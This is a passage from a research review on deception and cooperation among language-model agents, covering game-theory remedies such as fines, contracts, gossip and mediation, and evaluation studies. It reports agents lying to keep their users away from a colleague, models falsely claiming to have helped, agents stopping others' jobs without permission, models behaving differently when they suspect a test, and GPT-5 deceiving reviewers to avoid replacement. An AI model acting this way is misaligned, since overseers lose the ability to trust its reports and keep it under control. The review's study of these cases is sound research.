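so deceivers earn more whenever truth-tellers make up over 30% of the population. If fixed truth-tellers alone exceed that share, investigators die out and every agent that is free to change becomes a deceiver. A similar calculation shows that truth-tellers earn more than deceivers whenever investigators exceed 20%. Fixed investigators above that share therefore make honesty the better choice for everyone else.

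Song and colleagues conclude that adding more fixed agents is not always better, because each effect peaked and then declined. Part of the decline may be an artefact of how they counted. They describe the percentages as shares of the agents that were free to change, but the peaks in the fully connected population are what we would expect from shares of the whole population. With 20% fixed investigators, 80% of the population is free to change, and the reported share of truth-tellers is 80.0%. With 30% fixed truth-tellers, 70% is free to change, and the reported share of deceivers is 70.0%. If so, adding investigators beyond 20% leaves all the free agents honest but reduces their number. This can't explain the results in the scale-free network, where the effect peaked at 1% or 2%, fell, and partly recovered at around 30%.

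Investigating lowers an agent's payoff, so agents that can change strategy stop doing it once deception is rare. Fixed investigators continue only because the modeller doesn't let them stop. The model also assumes that investigation is perfectly reliable.

Checking less often can reduce the cost of monitoring. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring, so trust can be measured separately from cooperation. A player using the paper's trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat and checks its partner's action in every round. Once it has seen three more cooperative actions than defections, it cooperates without checking in three quarters of rounds and checks in the rest, which are chosen at random. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

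In a game of 50 rounds between two trusting agents, each checks about 15 times. If mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and each check subtracts 0.25, tit-for-tat loses 0.25 per round to checking and the trusting strategy loses only 0.07. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common when the deduction for checking was intermediate, and making trust available always increased cooperation. When the deduction was large, unconditional defection became the most common strategy.

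Perret and colleagues also included a strategy that exploits trust by cooperating until its partner trusts it, then defecting in every round. It defects about four times before the partner responds if the partner checks a quarter of rounds, and about 21 times if the partner checks only 4%. Such infrequent checking reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in the stag hunt and chicken, where there is less to gain by exploiting a trusting partner.

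Trust also helped when agents made mistakes. Tit-for-tat retaliates for every accidental defection, while a trusting agent overlooks those it doesn't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when about 2% to 3% of agents' actions were mistakes. So a lower q can improve cooperation if most of the defections that agents would have caught were accidents.

### Larger fines

A designer can reduce the amount of checking by raising the fine. If agents catch one lie in eight instead of one in four, the fine in the report game has to exceed 8 instead of 4. If the fine deters all lying, then in principle no agent has to pay it.

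In practice, honest agents will sometimes pay it by mistake. If f is the probability that an honest report triggers the fine, the condition becomes

$$(q-f)F > 1$$

If lies are fined with probability q = 0.25 and honest reports with probability f = 0.05, the fine must be above 5 to deter lying, and an honest agent loses at least 0.25 per round on average to false accusations. No fine deters lying if honest reports trigger it as often as lies do.

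An agent also can't pay more than it has. If the most that anyone can recover from a liar is the 3 it earned from an honest partner, deterrence requires catching more than one lie in three. Raising the fine above 3 adds no deterrence, so the designer has to improve detection instead.

Someone must also be willing to impose the fine. In the Diner's Dilemma experiment by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff. Some agents, called moralists, also punished those that failed to punish, which addresses the temptation to leave punishment to others. But each set-up was run only once, so the experiment can't show how much the moralists contributed.

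A fine must also target the right behaviour. In the public goods game with deceivers, fining only open defection led free-riders to hide their defection. The agents that restored cooperation both investigated and punished.

### Contracts that remove the gain

Agents can agree in advance that a defector will compensate its partner, instead of relying on an outside fine. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds such contracts to games between learning agents. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

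Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. The same contract works in the report game if every lie comes to light:

| | Other agent reports truthfully | Other agent misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Misreport | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Honesty is now dominant, since an agent earns 2 by being honest and 1.5 by lying if its partner is honest, and 0.5 rather than 0 if its partner lies. Both agents should accept the contract, because they would otherwise misreport and earn 0 each. Any transfer above 1 would be enough if every lie were detected. If only one lie in four is detected, the transfer has to be above 4, as the fine does. Unlike a fine, the transfer compensates the victim, but it also gives the recipient of a true report a reason to claim that it was false, so the agents would need a trusted way to settle the facts.

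Christoffersen and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium without empty threats has the highest possible total payoff if all agents observe the full state of the game, contracts can cover every relevant action, and only one agent makes proposals. The proof doesn't guarantee a fair division. In the report game, honesty raises the total from 0 to 4, and the proposer could demand a signing payment of almost 2, leaving its partner barely better off than without a contract. The result no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals.

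In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight learning agents reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma when they could sign contracts. Agents that could only give each other gifts did not, because a gift that nobody has promised in advance doesn't change which action earns an agent the most reward. Contracts were harder to learn in Cleanup, where agents eat apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. With four or eight agents, ordinary training fell short because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training the agents under random contracts, then letting them learn which ones to propose and accept.

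The researchers based these contracts on things the software could count, such as pieces of waste removed. A contract for honest reports needs an equally clear test of whether a report was true. Such a contract can depend on evidence that appears later, but it does little for claims that nobody can ever check.

### Agents that read one another's programs

Another way to remove the gain from lying is to make an agent's rule of behaviour visible before it acts. Suppose each agent in the report game submits a program that reads the other agent's program, and one agent's program is honest only with programs that will be honest in return. Its partner can no longer earn 3 by exploiting it, and can only earn 2 by being honest or 0 by misreporting. If neither agent can gain by replacing its program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

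Writing a program that recognises an honest partner is difficult. The simplest one cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it rejects programs that would behave the same way but are written differently. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

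Language models are much better at reading programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled almost all the names in the code.

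They then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Some agents only had to maximise their score. Others also had to avoid deception, and a third group had to use deception where it helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation gave two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only had to maximise their score took over.

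Transparency didn't eliminate deception, because the deceptive agents sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. After the first round, programs made much less use of the opponent's code because the agents had begun to rely on their opponents' past moves. This makes it hard to attribute the cooperative outcome to open programs, since repetition alone can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

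Glass replaces code with plain-language strategies. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all, after reading the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and applies the first player's. Glass assumes that extra units are worth less to a player that already has many, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving half as it loses from giving half away. The gain from persuading one more player to share with it therefore roughly makes up for the loss from sharing with five others.

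The highest-scoring of nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it. Unconditional sharing came eighth and unconditional taking came last. Unconditional sharers did badly partly because one strategy took from anyone that shared with exploiters. Its premise is that indiscriminate sharing helps exploiters, much as truth-tellers helped deceivers in the simulations of Song and colleagues.

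In this tournament, a strategy document is always accurate because the model acts directly on it. A company could publish one set of instructions for its agent and privately give it different ones, so the published document would be another report that others have to check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their assumption of perfect transparency may overstate what agents can know in practice.

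### Gossip and the choice of partners

An agent that will never meet the same partner again can't punish it, but can warn others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study this in a donor game. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. Each donor becomes a recipient in the next round with a new partner, and recipients tell everyone how their donors behaved. If donors help only those with a clean record, an agent that helps now loses c and receives b a round later. With a discount factor δ, helping is worthwhile if

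$$\delta \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

The threshold is 1/3 with the report game's values of c = 1 and b = 3. It is the same for two agents that meet repeatedly and detect every lie, so accurate gossip can fully replace a lasting relationship.

In a game with no fixed end, the language-model agents helped much more often when they could gossip. Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o Mini agents helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents 8%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish agents.

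However, gossip is itself cheap talk. A recipient in the donor game neither gains nor loses by reporting accurately, because it won't meet that donor again. Honest gossip can therefore be part of an equilibrium, although even a small reward for a false report could break that equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues note that cooperation collapses if all recipients send untruthful messages, and that universal defection remains an equilibrium.

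In one of several tests of dishonesty, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the colluders. In another test, donors could report on their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest and cooperative. Weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own long-term payoffs.

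These results are encouraging, but comparing gossip with experience works only for agents that have enough experience. A newcomer that hears two conflicting accounts has nothing to compare them with. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 0 or 1 and didn't tell the agents what the digits meant, cooperation dropped sharply.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained reinforcement learning agents to form opinions of the agents they can see, then average these with the opinions of agents within a certain distance. They found that how far opinions travelled affected cooperation in both a prisoner's dilemma and Harvest, a game in which agents can exhaust a shared supply of apples. Gossip also led to more peaceful and sustainable behaviour in Harvest. However, an agent's reputation directly affected its reward, so the designers had in effect built in a penalty for a bad reputation.

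Wu and Silva warn that shared opinions can settle on an inaccurate judgment. Suppose five agents average their opinions of a sixth, on a scale from −1 to 1. Four have no information and start at 0, and the fifth starts at −1. All five end up at −0.2, whether the fifth agent saw a real offence or invented one.

Keeping opinions private avoids this problem but creates another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a finding by Hilbe and colleagues that well-known rules for reputation-based cooperation can become unstable once observers have different information. If one agent refuses to help another that it considers dishonest, the refusal may look selfish to an observer that considers the second agent honest. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents also decide whether to gossip and whom to tell. This is realistic, but the resulting record may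 be incomplete even if every message in it is true.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of these studies test one remedy in one or two games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four remedies using the same six language-model agents in four social dilemmas. Three were repetition, reputation and contracts. The fourth was mediation, which lets agents delegate their decisions to a trusted third party that follows a published plan. In the report game, a mediator could report truthfully if both agents delegate to it and misreport for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegated, each would earn 2, and neither could gain by withdrawing.

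The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the replicator equation has shifted the population towards the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate this result for reputation.

| Remedy | Average payoff with equal shares of all models | After selection |
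|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, the newer models nearly always defected, and selection lowered payoffs further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that could use the remedy, and cooperation became almost complete. The improvement came from replacing weaker models, not from individual agents learning to cooperate. GPT-4o, for instance, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was the best choice.

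Contracts did best in the initial mix of models, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues showed in theory that a contract can raise the total payoff while giving most of the benefit to one side.

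The weak result for reputation is surprising because the agents saw accurate records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when the record was shorter or another round was less likely, although a lower chance of future rounds should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with gossip. Their agents played a simpler game, put more weight on the future and exchanged written judgments as well as records of actions. They usually played with copies of the same model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models. These differences make it hard to tell whether gossip is better than a plain record. A direct test would be to give the same mixed group either accurate records or gossip about the same actions.

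As evidence about honesty, the figures probably reflect favourable conditions. The software reported past actions correctly and enforced every contract, so no agent could lie about its record or dispute what it had done. Repetition may be the most practical remedy when the same agents meet often, since it needs no enforceable payments or trusted mediator.

### Training honesty without changing the payoffs

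Developers can also leave the game as it is and train an agent to be honest. The training can work like a fine that the agent imposes on itself. An outside observer may catch only one lie in four, but an agent that knows its statement is false could apply its own penalty every time. In the report game, an aversion to lying worth slightly more than 1 would then be enough to deter a lie, while an outside fine would have to be more than 4.

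The aversion changes which action the agent chooses, but not what each action earns its owner. In the report game, an honest agent earns 1 less per round than a misreporter, whatever share of the population is honest. Owners who care only about earnings will therefore switch to less honest agents. Tewolde and colleagues similarly object that cooperative prompts and training depend on users or developers choosing to apply them. In their games without a remedy, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. It averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, and selection removed it.

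Training can have a more lasting effect in a stag hunt, where honesty is the better choice once enough others are honest. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, training 90% of agents to hunt stag would put the population above the threshold of 7/8, so selection would lead the other 10% to hunt stag too. In the one-shot report game, the untrained 10% would keep getting higher payoffs than the rest, and others would copy them.

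How agents learn to respond to other agents' lies also matters. An agent trained never to lie, but not to check what it hears, plays the same role as the fixed truth-tellers of Song and colleagues, which increased deception among the other agents. Training it to question doubtful reports, or to stop dealing with agents that have misled it, would make it more like an investigator or a conditional cooperator, and would also affect what other agents gain by lying.

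## Judging whether a result carries over to deployed agents

Most experiments on honesty between language-model agents state the payoffs in a prompt and have a model play against copies of itself or a few other models. Deployed agents get no payoff table, and their partners and users have interests of their own. Several recent studies test how much these differences matter.

### Points and instructions

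In a payoff table, an agent that gets 3 is better off than one that gets 2. A language model may not care about the points at all, and a good way to find out is to make cooperation useless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did this in a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses their savings with probability p. A player who pays an equal share of the target keeps 20, while a player in a group that pays nothing can expect 40(1 − p). So the group does better by reaching the target only if

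$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When p is 0, there is no disaster to prevent, and contributing helps nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table shows their average contributions at zero risk, out of 40, under three prompts:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
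| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered made a large difference for three of them, which suggests that those three had understood their task as reaching the target.

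When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly knew which strategy earned more at each level of risk. But under the original prompt they contributed about 20 units both at a risk of 0.1, where members of a group that contributed nothing would have kept 36 each on average, and at a risk of 0.9, where they would have kept 4.

The same doubt applies to dishonesty. *When Agents Lie* prompted agents to maximise their own payout, so an agent that broke its word may have been following instructions. A study like this should also run the game without that instruction.

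### One payoff table, several stories

Language models often act differently in two situations that game theory treats as the same game because the players, choices and payoffs are the same. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons, and gave them to 15 models. In stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 47% of the time. Models made the choice that was best for the group about 11 percentage points less often when the researchers added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories. With only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and no story, models defected, which is the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time.

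The kind of story matters too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more often when a game is about sharing between friends than when it is about business. This evidence is weaker because the estimate comes from reconstructed versions of published rates for three models, not new experiments.

Some effects of prompt wording on cooperation are hard to anticipate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same payoff-maximising character to agents in either plain prose or a bulleted list. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt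 presented earlier rounds had little effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling the payoffs, which leaves the game formally the same, also changed how often models cooperated.

A cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in any other setting. Rates from stories are probably a better guide to deployed agents than rates from bare payoffs, since an agent at work reads emails and calendars. But the stories are still much tidier than the situations an agent meets at work. In the one about autonomous weapons, for example, the minister gets a description of all four outcomes, including which is best and which is worst.

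These studies measured cooperation, not honesty. There is less evidence on how wording affects talk, but it points the same way. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Mixtral 7% when the prompt told agents they could see only their neighbours' messages. This apparent difference in character disappeared when the prompt omitted that limit.

### Recognising a test

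A model that recognises an experiment may behave differently from one that believes it is deployed. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models that they were serving real users, then asked them whether they were in a test. The models said yes 15% to 55% of the time, and more often when the text they had read sounded like a researcher's. Cobben and colleagues searched models' written reasoning for signs that a model had noticed a test and changed its behaviour to pass it, and found them in 0.34% of cases.

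The two numbers measure different things. Asking a model the question may give it the idea, while searching its reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down. The low figure also counts only models that tried to look good.

Baek and colleagues argue that a model may instead misbehave because it infers that researchers are hoping for something interesting. They found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test, which fits their account but doesn't show that any particular lie was told for the researchers' benefit. Their experiments did not involve games, but the concern seems at least as serious there, because a prompt that asks for a public promise and then offers a private choice makes the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious. Awareness of the test could raise or lower the rate of broken promises, so besides reporting how often models suspect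 a test, researchers need to vary how realistic the setting looks and check whether the rate of lying changes.

### Copies are not independent players

When both players run on the same model, whatever leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too. That makes it strange to treat the other player's choice as fixed, as the usual argument for defecting does.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose an equilibrium for such players. Let m be the probability that, if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. In the report game (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1), suppose that both agents misreport. An agent that considers switching to honesty expects

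$$mR + (1-m)S = 2m - (1-m) = 3m - 1$$

Here m is the probability that if one agent switches between honesty and misreporting, the other switches too. With m = 0, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which both misreport. If both are honest, each gets 2, and an agent that considers misreporting expects mP + (1 − m)T = 3(1 − m), which is less than 2 if m is above 1/3. If both misreport, each gets 0, and an agent that considers honesty expects more than 0 if m is above 1/3. So two agents that are even moderately alike can sustain honesty in a single round, without punishment or reputation.

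Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, while causal decision theory does not, because the choice has no effect on the copy.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%.

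This could help deployed agents cooperate, but it depends on another report, this one about similarity, that may be false. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a dishonest partner might only have to claim to be similar. Two copies with different owners also have different instructions and private information, which should lower m by an unknown amount.

Being alike is a disadvantage when a task requires agents to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine either sent a request to one of two resources, A or B, or waited. A group could finish its eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of showing them all the same one, hardly changed the total number of requests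 to A. But it made choices within groups more varied, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs.

Replacing one agent with a different model can also make a successful group of copies fail. In the disaster game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

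### Honest with whom?

A deployed agent also answers to a user and to the company that operates it, and the payoffs in a game between agents may leave out these people's interests. Suppose that every true report in the report game reveals something the agent's owner wanted to keep private, which lowers the owner's payoff by 3. Each owner then gets 2 − 3 = −1 if both agents are honest, and 0 if both misreport. Mutual honesty still gives the agents their best joint score, but it is no longer the cooperative outcome for their owners. Likewise, if one agent audits another and they agree not to report each other's mistakes, they are cooperating with each other but deceiving the operator.

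Loyalty to the user can also lead an agent to deceive others. *AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave six models goals that conflicted with telling the truth, such as selling a product with a hidden fault. All six were fully truthful less than half the time. These are old models, and the prompts pointed out that the other party didn't know about the problem. Even so, the experiment shows why a lie to a customer may be weak evidence about how selfish an agent is, since the agent lied to do what its principal had asked.

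In a more recent experiment, the agent has to work out the conflict for itself. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees ask their personal agents to staff two tasks. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment. Bob can do only one of the tasks, and either Alice or Carol has to join him. The prompt instructs every agent not to reveal what its employee has said in private, but the agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

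Across seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to lie. Stronger instructions about confidentiality reduced the share of agents that disclosed the preference from 71% to 1%. Most runs ended without a valid staffing plan because neither agent gave way.

This looks like a game of chicken, since each agent wants the other to give way and both lose if neither does. But a social dilemma requires a good outcome when both give way, and here that would leave the second task without a data scientist. Honesty isn't the cooperative act either, because an agent could give way without explaining anything, and full disclosure would betray its employee. Taraz and colleagues also ruled out easier solutions, such as handing the decision to someone else, and they report that agents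 often said they suspected a test. The rate of 107 in 135 is therefore good evidence that agents will mislead each other without being told to, but not an estimate of how often they do it in ordinary office work.

### Teams with shared budgets and shared goals

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served every user. In one setting, the users were researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could exchange messages completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

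Selfishness explains little of this, so it is mostly not a tragedy of the commons. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but the group usually scored higher when they did.

The results from a simulated clinic fit a social dilemma even less well. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases. When the researchers told each agent to insist on a same-day visit for its patient, along with a few other instructions, success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In a social dilemma, the group would have done worse when agents pushed harder for their own side, but these agents had been doing too little for their own patients.

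Honesty comes up most directly in a setting where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, at least one agent made a claim about a person that nothing in its information supported. Such a claim could be a careless guess rather than a lie. Claude Opus 5, also one of the two Claude models tested, identified these claims. Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones or show that the claims caused the poor results.

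The runs more likely failed because agents completed orders before reading their messages. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% on a rerun without the block. The computing budget could become a test of honesty if some agents could exaggerate how urgent their jobs were. Researchers could then measure whether exaggerating gets a job run sooner, and how the total changes when every agent exaggerates.

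The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had no conflict of interest. A manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. Their task was to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because catching enough of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

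With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a program written by a team of agents than for one written by a single agent. The gap was only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In a second task, a news recommender, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

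Testing the whole program is a little like investigators' checking in the population models, since everyone benefits from it and each agent can leave it to someone else. But no agent gained by skipping it, so this was a game of pure common interest. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification. In a social dilemma, that agent would also need an incentive to do the job.

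An informal experiment posted on an online forum directly tested lying between models. GPT-5 played the leader of a team of agents and had made a mistake that could lead to its replacement. It deceived an AI reviewer about the mistake in 94% of runs and a human reviewer in 56%. In a second version, the reviewer was always an AI, and only the director who had ordered the review varied. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human, although the director never read the report. The prompt made clear that nobody would check the report, so a lower risk of getting caught is unlikely to explain the difference.

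This is a sender-receiver problem rather than a social dilemma, because the reviewer has nothing to misreport in return. The result also covers only one model, because the author found that newer models too often suspected they were being tested. If it holds more widely, experiments in which agents interact only with other agents would overstate how much the same models lie when a person is involved.

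The bidding contests between language-model agents are closer to a real marketplace. But the bidders' lies harm the client rather than each other, so the contests too only resemble a social dilemma about honesty.

### Incentives or puzzles

One view is that simple games isolate incentives that will recur wherever agents compete. Models respond to those incentives to some extent, even inside a story. In experiments by Cobben and colleagues, models cooperated in 77% of chicken stories, where mutual defection is a catastrophe, compared with 47% of prisoner's dilemma stories. When the models exchanged messages before playing chicken, the rate of mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. Driving straight is the best response to a player who will swerve, so one could have predicted this behavior from a payoff table.

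Incentives can also matter when models ignore them, because owners may switch to models that earn more. In the disaster game, Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied whichever model earned more. Selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a risk of 0.9, groups of the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, however, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its share.

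The opposing view is that these games mostly measure how a model interprets a puzzle. The contributions at zero risk and the effect of a bulleted list are hard to explain otherwise. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim from a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it, and that a claim about language models in general needs evidence from several model families. Models also differ far more than their shared incentives would suggest. In the same prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between model generations, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

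The sceptics seem to be right that the share of promises a model broke in Shi and colleagues' game is a poor guide to how many it would break at work. The games are better evidence about which behaviour is advantageous, since that depends on the rules and on what owners reward, and much less on how a model interprets a prompt. Even then, researchers have to show that the deployed setting has the same payoffs as the game, which most studies of agents at work have not tried to do. It would also help to test the same models in a promise game and in a task like the shared computing budget, with room to exaggerate, to see whether the models that mislead their partners in one also do so in the other.
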